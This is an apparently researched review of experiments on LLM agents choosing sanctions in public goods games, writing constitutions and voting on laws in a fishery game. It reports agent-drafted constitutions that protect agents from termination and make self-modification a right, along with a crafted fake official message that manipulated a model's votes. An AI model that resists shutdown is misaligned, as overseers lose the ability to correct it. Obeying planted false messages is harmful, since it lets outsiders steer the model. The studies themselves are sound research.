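The o1-mini agents migrated in the opposite direction from people. One of them joined the sanctioning group in round 1, saying that sanctions would encourage others to contribute, and gave 10 tokens itself. The others punished it so heavily that it ended the round with about −10.7 tokens. It moved to the other group in round 2, contributed nothing and was still citing its bad first round in round 6. Each agent sees a record of its last five rounds, including the reasons it gave for its choices. After round 6, this agent's record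 no longer showed the punishment but still included its reasons for staying away.

Among people, the costly early punishments soon paid off. The o1-mini groups never reached that stage, and their contributions eventually fell to zero.

The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort hardly changed. In one medium-effort run, all seven agents chose the institution with sanctions in every round, contributed exactly 10 tokens and neither rewarded nor punished anyone. Each earned 46 tokens a round, 6 fewer than if they had all contributed everything, but none of them tried giving more. By round 15, the agent whose explanations were published justified its choice by saying that all the agents had always chosen the same way.

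The o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini agents moved back and forth between the groups with and without sanctions. One o1-preview agent left the sanctioning group in round 4 for a guaranteed 40 tokens, returned a few rounds later and earned 66 tokens in round 9, when others gave it 19 tokens in rewards. It then went back to the group without sanctions, and later decided to try sanctions again.

The agents' steady choices look like institutional inertia, but this experiment cannot measure inertia because no agent started in an assigned group. The original experiment with humans has the same limitation.

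The reasons agents gave are of limited help in explaining their choices. GPT-4o sorted the explanations for choosing an institution into categories, and maximising earnings appeared in about 94% of them, both for the increasingly cooperative models and for o1-mini. The cooperative models mentioned encouraging cooperation more often than o1-mini did (83% compared with 29%), while o1-mini more often wanted to avoid risk (37% compared with 6%) or complexity (27% compared with less than 1%). A wish to keep things as they were appeared in only 1% of explanations from the cooperative models and 9% from the models that hardly changed. Agents' explanations can also differ from their actions, as when one o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute all 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

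### They join the group with sanctions but rarely punish

People in the 2006 experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model in the table gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o agents hardly punished at all.

Rewards can sustain cooperation if they depend on what an agent contributes. In a group of seven, an agent loses 0.77 tokens for each token it contributes, so its rewards must rise by at least that much per token to make up the loss. One Llama agent decided to reward everyone equally. If every agent did that, none would gain anything by contributing more.

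Sanctions may have had little to do with the Llama agents' high contributions. When the researchers cut the damage from a punishment from 3 tokens to 1, Llama agents contributed 94% of their tokens, the same as before. When they instead tripled the cost of punishing, the figure was 92%. GPT-4o-mini agents contributed almost 15 tokens on average even though they spent 41% of their rounds in the group without sanctions. These models may simply tend to contribute and to pick the option that sounds cooperative. Assigning some Llama groups to play without sanctions would show whether the institution affects how much they contribute, but the researchers did not do this.

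Punishment also reduces the group's total earnings. Each token an agent spends on it removes four from the total, the one spent and the three the target loses. A contributed token adds only 0.6, so each token spent on punishment has to bring in about 6.7 tokens of extra contributions, in that round or later ones, to make up for the loss.

Members of the high-effort o3-mini group contributed an average of 12.6 tokens, which could have earned them 47.5 a round. Punishment destroyed 10.6 of that, so they earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o-mini agents lost about 7.5 tokens a round to punishment. GPT-4o agents lost almost nothing and earned more than any other model's agents, although Llama agents contributed 5 tokens more than they did.

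### Newer models and longer menus

All of these models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest newer evidence is *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where selfish play hurts the group. When the agents played each game only once, the newer models nearly always made the selfish choice, with or without reasoning. In 2025, reasoning models had been more selfish than ordinary ones, but this gap had largely closed because the ordinary models had become selfish too.

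However, Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, while the 2025 study deliberately gave its agents no goal. Both studies tested GPT-4o, in slightly different versions. It never contributed 5 tokens or fewer in the 2025 experiment, yet it free-rode about 80% of the time in the 2026 public goods game, which had three players and a single round. Much of the apparent change between generations could therefore come from the set-up.

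Tewolde and colleagues also tested arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile without anyone having to punish. One is a contract, which sets payments between players based on what they do. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2 points, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

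Another is a mediator, a program that plays for anyone who delegates their decision to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating then never leaves a player worse off than defecting would, and if both delegate, they get 2 each.

In this study every agent drafted a contract or mediator, and the group chose one by approval voting, where each agent can vote for any number of proposals. Agents could still refuse to sign the contract or let the mediator decide for them. Payoffs were scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The average was 0.07 with no arrangement, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. Playing repeatedly with the same partners gave 0.59, while showing agents the past behaviour of new partners gave only 0.23 to 0.32, depending on how much of the history they saw. Newer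 models can evidently agree on a useful arrangement and benefit from it, even when instructed to be selfish. But the researchers decided whether each group got contracts, mediators or neither, so the study does not show which the agents would have picked.

In one task in *M3-BENCH* (2026), five agents vote on their rules in each of eight periods. They choose a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 tokens and whether each token of punishment does 0, 1 or 2 units of damage. The majority decides, and the agents then contribute and may punish. The nine possible combinations include one with no minimum and punishment that does no damage. Because agents vote every period, the task could also show whether groups keep their first rule. However, the options are all settings of one institution, and groups cannot choose anything else.

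Agents could also be offered whole systems of government, but no study seems to have let LLM agents switch between them. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) compares seven systems modelled on historical political institutions, but the researchers imposed each one and kept it fixed. It finds gaps of more than 57 percentage points between the best and worst systems for the same model, so the choice would clearly matter.

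### Is it a mistake to avoid sanctions?

Among people, sanctions usually raise contributions enough to cover their cost. Two studies from 2026 tested whether punishment has this effect on LLM agents. Both used groups of four that played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member. As in the 2025 experiment, an agent could pay 1 token to take 3 from another. The agents could not choose whether their group allowed punishment. When people play this game, punishment raises their final contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15.

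*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of one open model, Qwen 2.5. At every size, final contributions were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it.

One reason is that the agents often punished the wrong members. In this game, an agent loses 0.6 tokens for each token it contributes and 3 for each punishment point it receives. Punishment therefore makes contributing worthwhile only if each extra token an agent contributes reduces its punishment by more than 0.2 points. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, by as much as 0.62 for each extra token. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more, by 0.25 for each token they held back. If that figure is in punishment points, contributing left an agent slightly better off than free-riding. Yet those groups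 contributed less on average with punishment (7.5 tokens) than without it (8.0), so the agents seem not to have responded to the incentive.

Teo looked for two other explanations. Agents did not appear to be taking revenge, since being punished in one round hardly affected how much they punished in the next. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference, although he warns that who punished whom changed a good deal with the wording. His software also counted any answer it could not read as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than he reported.

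*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) covers a wider range of models. He could compare groups with and without punishment for nine small open models. In four of them, final contributions were significantly lower with punishment, by as much as 53% of an agent's 20 tokens. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. Median spending on punishment across models was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. Including the targets' losses, that destroys 10 tokens per agent per round, while full contributions can add at most 12.

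The comparison with people is a little unfair, because many of these agents already contributed a lot without punishment. Human contributions without punishment fall to around 15% of what players have by the last round. The 11 models for which Bin Tareaf had enough runs ended at about 74% on average, and several were close to 100%, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions. This explains why there were few gains, but not why some contributions fell.

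*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which costly punishment helped agents based on one model keep cooperating in a repeated donation game. Both 2026 tests also imposed punishment instead of letting agents choose it, and groups of people cooperate more under a rule they have chosen. The tests used small models, and larger ones may aim their punishments better, as the largest Qwen model did. Neither study shows how the strongest current models would respond.

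On this evidence, the o1-mini agent that left after its first round made a reasonable choice. It had lost heavily to punishment, and it could count on at least 40 tokens a round by joining the other group and contributing nothing. The high-effort o3-mini agents, which mostly chose sanctions, earned less than that. Leaving would have been a mistake if punishment was about to make the others contribute, as it does among people, but nothing in the o1-mini groups suggests that it was.

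A model's readiness to choose sanctions also doesn't show that it understands them. Llama agents joined the sanctioning institution almost every time, then mostly gave out rewards, and might have contributed just as much without it. A group can spend less on securing cooperation if its rules remove the temptation to cheat. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of every trade in a market of 18 agents worked better than costly sanctions. Agents may also prefer to avoid such sanctions, since the groups in *Internal vs. External* (2026) that wrote their own rules left out costly punishment by members in all 30 runs.

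## What rules do LLM agents write when they start with none?

When LLM agents start without rules, they mostly write minimum contributions and penalties for missing them, but they seldom make anyone responsible for imposing the penalties. The most direct evidence comes from *Internal vs. External*, which compares rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that an automated search wrote for them. The researchers ran 180 games, each with six agents running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

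### Three starting points

Some groups had no constitution, some had a finished one that they could not change, and the rest started with a blank one that they could amend. In the groups that started with a blank constitution, every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments to add, change or repeal a rule. An amendment passed if more agents voted for it than against it. The researchers switched off the debate stage, so agents voted straight after proposing.

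The search that wrote these finished constitutions comes from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. The search runs a game under a set of rules, scores the result, and passes the score and a log of the agents' actions to an LLM, which rewrites some of the rules for the next attempt. It keeps three populations of ten rule sets each and runs for 30 iterations. Every five iterations, it copies the best fifth of each population to its neighbours so that good rules from different populations can combine. In the original study, the best score rose from 0.10 at the first iteration to 0.58 at the 23rd, when the LLM added a rule to deposit resources before doing anything else.

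The groups in *Internal vs. External* played one of three games. In the gridworld, agents gather materials on a small map for their team's building project and can attack or rob one another. The public goods game lasts 40 rounds. Each agent gets 10 tokens a round, the software multiplies contributions by 1.5, and an agent can pay 1 token to take 3 from another. In the trading game, agents exchange goods in pairs without knowing what the others need. In all three, an "overseer" in the software removes the weakest agent every ten turns, which in the public goods game means the poorest.

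The researchers gave each run a stability score:

*S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*

Here *P* is productivity, *V* is the share of agents still in the game at the end, and *C* is harm, such as attacks or punishment. Each lies between 0 and 1. Because the overseer removes agents on a fixed schedule, *V* is the same whatever the rules, so any difference in scores comes from productivity and harm. These are the averages over ten runs each:

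| Game | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

The imposed rules clearly did best in the gridworld and the public goods game. Agents' own rules did better than no rules in the public goods game, but in the gridworld that difference could be due to chance. In trading, no difference was statistically significant.

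### Did punishment make the imposed rules work?

The imposed constitution for the public goods game had three rules. Agents should contribute all 10 tokens every round, announce that they will do so, and spend one token to punish anyone who gave less in the previous round. If everyone obeys, the punishment is a strong deterrent, because in a group of six an agent that keeps its 10 tokens gains 7.5 and then loses 15 when the other five punish it.

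The scores suggest that agents hardly ever had to carry out this threat. Productivity here is the average wealth of all six agents, including those the overseer removed, divided by what an agent would own after 40 rounds of full contributions. From the rules of the game, that works out as

*P* = (0.75 × (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) − 4*C*) / *m*

where *m* is the multiplier, *c* is the share of their tokens that agents contribute, and *C* is the share of the token budget that they spend on punishment. The 0.75 allows for removed agents, which stop earning, and the 4 is there because each token of punishment destroys four tokens in all. If agents contribute everything and never punish, *P* is 0.75 and the score is 0.475. Groups with the imposed rules averaged 0.472, so they must have contributed nearly everything from the first round, which left almost nobody to punish.

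The researchers attribute much of the imposed rules' advantage to punishment, but they did not test those rules without the punishment rule. Agents may have contributed because of the threat of punishment, or just because they were instructed to contribute 10 tokens.

The groups that wrote their own rules had none for the first ten rounds. A group that contributed nothing in those rounds and everything afterwards would score only 0.433, so this late start could explain up to about 0.04 of the 0.10 gap between the two kinds of constitution.

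### Penalties that nobody imposes

The researchers sorted the agents' rules by keyword. Of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules, 27 adopted a minimum contribution or a similar threshold, 29 adopted penalties, and 15 adopted some form of redistribution. None proposed a rule that members should pay to punish one another.

In the public goods group with the best score, every player had to contribute between 1% and 10% of its wealth each round, and any shortfall was to be deducted automatically from its account. But the software never deducted anything, and agents read the rule and decided whether to comply. In Ostrom's terms, the minimum was still a norm, because nobody was responsible for imposing the penalty (the "or else"). The minimum was also very low, since a player with 100 tokens had to give only one. The group contributed at least 55% of its tokens anyway, so the rule's wording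 can hardly explain the group's success.

The agents wrote penalties into 29 of 30 constitutions. This fits poorly with the researchers' explanation for the missing punishment, which is that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. The agents were willing to write sanctions as long as no member had to pay for them. People similarly prefer cheap automatic fines to punishment by peers, and an automatic deduction must have looked free to these agents.

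The agents also punished each other while playing. The clearest evidence comes from games in which the researchers set the multiplier to 1. Contributions then only move tokens between agents, so only punishment can lower average wealth. By the formula above, groups without a constitution spent about 58 tokens a game on punishment, and groups with their own rules spent about 11. The paper's tables list harm as zero in every public goods run, but the published average scores match these amounts of punishment to three decimal places. Some of the punishment may have been rivalry, because paying 1 token to take 3 from another agent gains the punisher 2 tokens relative to that agent, which helps when the overseer is about to remove the poorest.

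The prompt is a more likely reason for the missing rule. The instructions for proposing amendments did not mention that agents could punish. They included questions about whether agents were being eliminated and how to balance survival and productivity, which point towards relief funds and softer penalties. The instructions for the search, by contrast, listed punishment and its price and gave the exact formula to maximise. The trading game had no punishment action, so the evidence for the finding comes from the ten public goods runs, or from twenty runs if attacks in the gridworld count as a possible sanction.

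The model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the punishment rule for the search. Other models might still behave differently as members of a group.

The agents also had few chances to learn. A public goods group held four votes during a single game, while the search could test one constitution after another in complete games. These chances to learn may matter more than whether the rules are written by a member of the group. In the original study of the search, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a constitution for a 40-turn gridworld in one attempt, knowing what the score rewarded. Like the search, it was outside the group, but its rules scored 0.332, compared with 0.556 for the search.

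Two experiments would separate these causes. In one, the deliberating agents would receive the instructions used in the search, including the list of actions and the scoring formula. In the other, an outside model would write rules from the agents' instructions and the record of a single game. If that model also left out punishment, reluctance to punish fellow members could not be the reason.

### Do agents revise the rules they wrote?

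Agents do revise rules they have adopted, but the researchers do not report how often agents amended or repealed one. They published the final constitution from the best-scoring run of each game, 13 rules in all, and the wording of at least five shows that agents had changed an earlier version. These changes mostly made the rules more lenient. One cut a penalty from 10% to 5% of an agent's share of resources, another lowered the minimum contribution to 1% of wealth, and a third let low contributors receive help for longer. Repealed rules do not appear in the final constitutions, and the best-scoring runs may differ from the rest, so these texts cannot be used to estimate a typical rate of revision.

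### When contributing stops paying

The other 90 games tested what happens to each kind of constitution when the incentives change. The researchers left the imposed rules unchanged and lowered the multiplier in the public goods game. At a multiplier of 0.75, contributing destroys value. If every agent contributes all 10 of its tokens in a round, each gets back 7.5.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Imposed rules |
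|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the researchers always measured productivity against full contributions, which are worth less when the multiplier is low. Ranked within each row, the imposed rules drop from first place to last as the multiplier falls. Agents under those rules still contributed about 99% of their tokens at a multiplier of 0.75, although nothing forced them to. The rule was now costing them money, but they had no procedure for repealing it and didn't ignore it.

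The researchers conclude that agents' own rules adapt to the incentives, and they suggest combining an imposed constitution with later amendments. However, their figures don't show much adaptation. Each run's productivity and score are enough to calculate how much agents contributed and punished. On average, groups with their own rules contributed about 34% of their tokens when the multiplier was 1.5 and 35% when it was 0.75. Groups without a constitution did respond to the change, contributing about 14% at 1.5 and 1% at 0.75.

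At 0.75, groups with their own rules did better than groups with no constitution because they punished less. Without the losses from punishment, they would have scored about 0.56 and the groups with no constitution about 0.60. They beat the groups with imposed rules because their constitutions didn't get them to contribute everything. A vague constitution did less damage than a precise one that had become wrong, but this is a weaker advantage than being able to adapt.

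### Contracts that the software enforces

Automatic penalties work much better when something collects them. In the study by Tewolde and colleagues, agents designed contracts that set a payment for each action, and the software collected the payments.

In the study's public goods game, three players each have one point, which they can keep or contribute. Each contributed point becomes 1.5 points, which the three players share equally, so a player who contributes loses half a point. If a contract charges 1 point for keeping, contributing leaves a player half a point better off than keeping, whatever the others do, and nobody has to give up points to punish anyone.

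The models were good at writing such contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of their proposals made contributing at least as good as keeping, whatever the other players did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% did the same for cooperating. Most models did worse in a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest money with another. Between 50% and 67% of their contracts made cooperation stable, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

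In most of the games, players also unanimously approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time. The winning contract took effect only if all players signed it, which they did even more often. With contracts, players in the public goods game earned an average of 1.44 points out of a possible 1.5, compared with 1.02 without any arrangement. Mediators bound players less tightly, because each player could decide separately whether to delegate, and the weaker models often did not.

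A binding contract can also commit a player to a bad deal. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, though its results varied widely between repetitions.

These agents had more help than the GPT-OSS groups. The researchers asked them for a contract in a fixed format that the software could enforce, and explained how the payments worked. So the study shows that models can design an enforceable rule when asked, but not that they would think to do so themselves.

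### Harvest limits that members enforce

Another design gives agents the means to enforce norms but leaves the enforcement to them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents harvest a shared resource without being told how their actions translate into payoffs. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a short norm in plain language, such as a limit on harvests, and the group votes on the proposals. The software sends the winning norm to every agent for the next round.

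Each agent sees what a few others have recently done, judges for itself whether they broke this norm, and can pay to punish them. No program checks compliance. The agents write the norm, but the researchers provide the option to punish, which the constitutions in *Internal vs. External* lacked. Gupta and colleagues first tested the framework with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation faded after the researchers switched punishment off, though LLM agents may react differently.

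The group adopts a norm by vote every round, so an old norm survives only if an agent proposes it again and it wins. In *Internal vs. External*, by contrast, a rule stayed in force until a majority changed it.

### Laws that govern nobody

In other experiments, agents write laws but never have to live under them. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) gave agents four legal problems about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one of the proposals. The name comes from Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play, but here a winning law only earned its author points and did not change the next round.

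Groups of ten agents, each using a different open model, chose a clear winner in 90 of 120 rounds. This is more agreement than the scoring encouraged, since each agent received 5 points if all ten voted for themselves, while a clear winner received 10 and the other nine got nothing. No model in these mixed groups voted for its own proposal more than 44% of the time on average. Self-voting was often much more common when all the agents used the same model, reaching 87% for Llama 2.

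Agents could not vote to keep the existing law, so a proposal only had to beat the other proposals. The share of rounds with a winner, 75%, therefore does not measure how readily agents accept new laws.

The largest collection of agent-written law comes from *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), in which six models drafted 40 constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the parts: a secretary and five debaters with different outlooks, including a libertarian and an expert on digital rights. Half the sessions added an authoritarian character, the "Hegemon". The debaters proposed articles, commented on each other's ideas and made final arguments. The secretary then wrote the constitution, and the debaters voted on it clause by clause.

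The Hegemon voted against 25% of clauses and the libertarian against 15%, but the pragmatist and the communitarian each opposed only 2%. Clauses passed by majority rule among five or six voters, so no single opponent could block one. Two of the models failed to play the Hegemon as an opponent and had it vote for everything. The constitutions from sessions with a Hegemon covered the same themes as the others, so including a dissenter had no measurable effect on the text.

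The 40 constitutions contain 627 clauses. All 40 prohibit "digital slavery", and 38 include clauses on ending an agent's existence, most often to protect it from arbitrary termination. Of the 49 clauses about agents modifying themselves, 41 make it a right. These clauses are weak evidence of what agents would want for themselves, because the researchers asked for rights, obligations and prohibitions, and they attribute much of what the constitutions share to that request. Small features of the set-up mattered too. The digital rights expert always proposed first, because its file came first alphabetically, and it supplied 36% of the clauses whose origin the researchers could trace. Humans appeared in 9 of the 20 constitutions for a world open to them and in 4 of the 20 for a world closed to them. Because the task affected what agents wrote, it is more plausible that the GPT-OSS groups left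 punishment out of their rules because the request for amendments did not mention it, although the instructions for the public goods game did.

The drafts also have the same gap in enforcement. Of the 86 clauses on ending an agent, only 18 specify who may do it. Another 27 require due process or a judicial procedure without naming anyone to judge the case, and most provide no remedy for an agent that was wrongly shut down.

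## Why do LLM agents vote down laws they have drafted?

In the fishery where LLM agents write their laws as short programs, they rejected about three-quarters of their own proposals, passing 531 of the 2,171 that Rehm counted. They approved about a third of catch limits but almost never voted to remove a named member. Their votes on removal depend on who has to leave, how soon, and whether the group can survive otherwise. Catch limits may often fail because several similar drafts compete in the same round.

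### Three versions of the lake

The game builds on *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), an earlier fishery in which agents see each other's catches and talk, but cannot write laws. Rehm added lawmaking and the risk of starvation. The stock of fish in the next round is

*S*(next) = min(*K*, 2 × (*S* − *C*))

where *S* is the present stock, *C* is the total catch and *K* is the most fish the lake can hold. A full lake can therefore supply *K*/2 fish every round. Each agent needs 7 fish a round and can save any surplus in a personal account. If its catch and savings together fall below 7, it leaves the game for good.

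Five agents need 35 fish a round. In the ample fishery, *K* stays at 100 and the lake supplies 50 fish. In the tight fishery, *K* drops in steps to 65 early in the game, and the lake then supplies 32.5. All five agents can survive only if they save enough in the first rounds to cover the shortfall. In the poor fishery, *K* drops to 56 and the lake then supplies 28, exactly enough for four, so the group has to find other resources, lose a member or use up the lake.

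Each agent can propose one law per round. A law can set catch limits and penalties, move money between personal accounts and a common treasury, or remove members. It cannot create money or set a catch limit so low that an agent must starve. Agents cannot set up a court or a reputation system, because the software has no commands for either.

Rehm tested eight models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Qwen family. Each model played five runs in each fishery, so every comparison between groups with and without lawmaking has 40 runs on each side.

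### Laws helped when there was plenty of fish

The main measure is the share of runs that last all 12 rounds without anyone starving. In the ample fishery, this share rose from 52.5% without lawmaking to 75% with it. The p-value is .035, which is consistent with 12 matched pairs of runs in which only the group with lawmaking succeeded and 3 in which only the group without it did. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value is .211, so the gain could well be due to chance. In the poor fishery, the share rose from 0% to 2.5%, which is a single run.

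An earlier version of the paper, *From Certain Doom to Survival*, tested the same models except for a different small Mistral model. In its tight fishery, 5% of runs succeeded both with and without lawmaking.

The results for individual models in that version suggest that laws were not the only reason for the gain in ample runs. GPT-5.4 Nano groups succeeded in four of five ample runs without lawmaking and in all five with it, yet they never passed a law. The evidence that laws helped is stronger for Claude Haiku 4.5 groups, which failed in all five ample runs without lawmaking, succeeded in four of five with it, and passed laws often.

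### Many drafts compete for few places

Catch limits passed 35.4% of the time. Welfare laws, which move money between accounts or out of the treasury, passed 23.4% of the time, and laws to remove a named member passed 1.6% of the time.

The earlier version also gives the votes for each model. These figures cover 15 runs per model, five in each fishery:

| Model | Laws voted on | Laws passed | Share passed | Laws passed per run |
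|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 524 | 90 | 17% | 6.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 429 | 60 | 14% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 293 | 41 | 14% | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 268 | 48 | 18% | 3.2 |
| Ministral 14B | 247 | 73 | 30% | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 189 | 77 | 41% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 16 | 13 | 81% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Apart from GPT-5.4 Nano, the models that drafted the most laws mostly approved the smallest shares of them. Sonnet groups passed slightly more laws per run than Haiku groups, even though their lower approval rate makes them look far more reluctant.

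Agents may vote down laws they have drafted because several drafts can compete on one ballot. If all five agents propose a similar catch limit and the group wants only one, four drafts fail even though the group gets its law. Agents may also prefer their own drafts, as the single-model groups in *NomicLaw* often did. If each agent voted only for its own, every draft would get one vote out of five and none would pass. Rehm did not test either explanation. A simple test would be to have agents rank the drafts, then vote yes or no on the winner alone.

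Some laws also deserved to fail, such as the many welfare laws in the poor fishery that would have handed out money from an empty treasury. Approved laws didn't always work either. One group approved a law to top up members' accounts without taking the money from anywhere. The law passed the software's test because no account needed a top-up at the time, but the software cancelled the payment whenever one came due.

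### Removing someone now or later

To find out why removal laws fail, Rehm took one that a group of Mistral Small 4 agents had enacted in the poor fishery and changed its details. Once the stock fell to a set level, the original law limited each agent to the fish it needed to survive and removed any agent that still could not reach 7. The stock was already that low when the group voted, but no agent was falling short, so the preview showed catch limits and no removal.

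Rehm then put versions of this law to all eight models, one ballot at a time and without any game history. In one version, the trigger was just above the current stock, so the law would take effect at once, and the preview included the name of the agent to be removed. In another, the trigger was 10 fish, well below the current stock, and the preview included no names. The models approved the immediate removal on 8% of ballots, compared with 55% for the deferred one.

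Two further versions of the law raised the struggling agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. They won 60% of ballots when the law took effect at once and 63% when it was deferred. Removing the agent lowered approval by 52 points for the immediate law but only 8 points for the deferred one.

Every ballot contained either the code or a summary that mentioned the deferred removal, and voters expressed ethical concern on 74% of the deferred ballots, so the agents were not simply unaware of it. They also had a sensible reason to object less, because the stock might never fall to 10 fish.

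The gap between 8% and 55% combines two changes, since the deferred version both delays the removal and leaves out the name. A follow-up experiment separated them:

| | No agent named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15% | 9% |
| Removal later | 55% | 33% |

Delaying the removal affected approval more than naming an agent did. Naming made a large difference mainly when the removal was deferred and the voter was the one named. In that case approval fell from 54% to 15%, while naming another agent lowered it only from 56% to 51%. Models varied widely. Haiku agents approved every deferred removal that named nobody but no immediate ones, while GPT-5.4 Nano agents rejected nearly all of both.

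Groups in the live games lost members to deferred removals. One Sonnet group voted 3–2 for a law that would remove members if the stock fell below 60% of the lake's capacity, and lost a member in the next round. A group using Qwen 3.5 122B unanimously passed a law whose preview showed all five agents still in the game. Two rounds later, the law removed four of them. Both runs lasted 12 rounds without starvation, so both counted as successes.

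### Reasoning, a single decider and a reserve

Because removed members do not count as starved, the survival measure can rise without more agents staying in the game. The earlier version of the paper reports three changes to the poor fishery, all with lawmaking:

| Poor fishery | Runs without starvation | Average agents left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5% | 0.53 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.80 |
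| Single decider | 15.0% | 0.50 |
| Starting reserve | 27.5% | 1.57 |

Agents approved 25% of removal laws when they used extended reasoning before each answer, up from 2%. However, 22 of the 31 removal laws that passed came from groups using the two GPT-5.4 models. At least six of those laws had a removal clause that was inactive at the time of the vote. The approval rate for all laws also rose with extended reasoning, from 18% to 46%, but the 18% covers all three fisheries and the 46% covers only the poor fishery.

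Approving more laws did not always help. Qwen 3.5 Flash agents with extended reasoning passed 98% of the laws they voted on, but the fishery collapsed in all five of their runs, after fewer than three rounds on average.

In single ballots on a fixed law for removing someone, extended reasoning raised approval by 14 points when fish were scarce and lowered it by 2 points when they were plentiful. These figures cover the five models that allowed a matched comparison. In 94% of the cases where the vote changed from no to yes, the agent expressed ethical concern with both votes.

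A single decider could enact any valid law without a vote. All six successful runs came from two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Sonnet 4.5. Voting did block removals, but on average no more agents were left at the end without it.

With the reserve, the treasury started with 100 fish. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents are short by 7 fish a round, so 100 fish can cover the shortfall for about 14 rounds, which is longer than the game lasts. But the agents must pass a law to pay the fish out. All ten groups that never passed such a law failed, while 7 of the 17 that passed one in the first round succeeded. Qwen 3.5 Flash groups kept all five members alive in every run. Some groups that couldn't agree to remove anyone might therefore have survived if they'd had something to share.

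If a greedy member is causing the problem, rather than a poor lake, a group can also undo the damage without removing anyone. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, one greedy outsider emptied a similar fishery within two or three rounds. When a majority could vote to return an offender's catch to the lake, results were 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four model families.

### How a note changes the vote

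Rehm also ran 5,760 single ballots on a simpler law that removed one named agent. On ballots with no added note, across all three levels of scarcity, agents voted to remove another agent 50% of the time and themselves 15% of the time.

Scarcity made a large difference. The ballot for the poor lake stated that five agents could not survive but four could. On these ballots, 34% of agents voted for their own removal. For seven of the eight models, the published totals imply that at least 86% voted to remove somebody else. At that rate, a removal law would easily win a majority.

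The live groups almost never passed one, perhaps because nobody did the arithmetic for them. The kind of law also matters. When the replayed conservation law named the agent it would remove, it won only 18% of ballots under fatal scarcity. The law did not present removing that agent as the way to save the other four.

Adding a note at the start of the ballot changed how agents voted on self-removal in the poor lake. Approval was 34% without a note. It fell to 2.5% with a note telling agents to put their own survival first, and rose to 91% with a note about communal duty.

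In the communal note, Rehm told agents that voting for removals the group needed was a virtue, that they should trust those who proposed them, and that sacrifice would be rewarded through the group's survival. This is close to telling the agent to vote yes, and Rehm treats the effect as an upper limit on what framing can do. When he added that removal would severely harm the agent, approval fell from 91% to 74%, still far above the figure without a note.

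False information can have a similar effect. In one test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve an unnecessary removal in the ample fishery. The most effective message was a fake official correction, which claimed that the lake could not feed everyone, that the agent facing removal had agreed to leave and that it would receive support. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40. Qwen's votes were sensible given the false information it had received.

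### Harm, self-interest or the form of the ballot?

Reluctance to harm others explains some of the votes. A note describing severe harm to the removed agent lowered approval by 9 points, averaged over the three levels of scarcity. A note saying the agent would leave peacefully and succeed in another profession raised approval by only 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 5. If fear of doing harm were the main obstacle, this reassurance should have raised approval more, unless the agents didn't believe it. They still expressed ethical concern on 94% of the ballots with this note.

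Agents' stated ethical concerns are a poor guide to how they vote. In the live games with extended reasoning, Sonnet agents mentioned such concerns in 66% of their votes for removal and 32% of their votes against it, perhaps because they felt more need to justify a yes. The need for a removal mattered much more, since approval was 50 percentage points higher in the poor lake than in the ample one. Agents seem to weigh the harm of a removal against the need for it, and in the ample lake, where everyone could survive, voting no was the better choice.

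Self-interest had a large effect on individual votes. Agents were 34 percentage points less likely to approve their own removal than another member's. But a law that removes one member threatens only one voter in five, and the other four can outvote that agent. Self-interest can block such a law only if other members fear they will be removed next. It is more likely to block laws that would remove several members at once.

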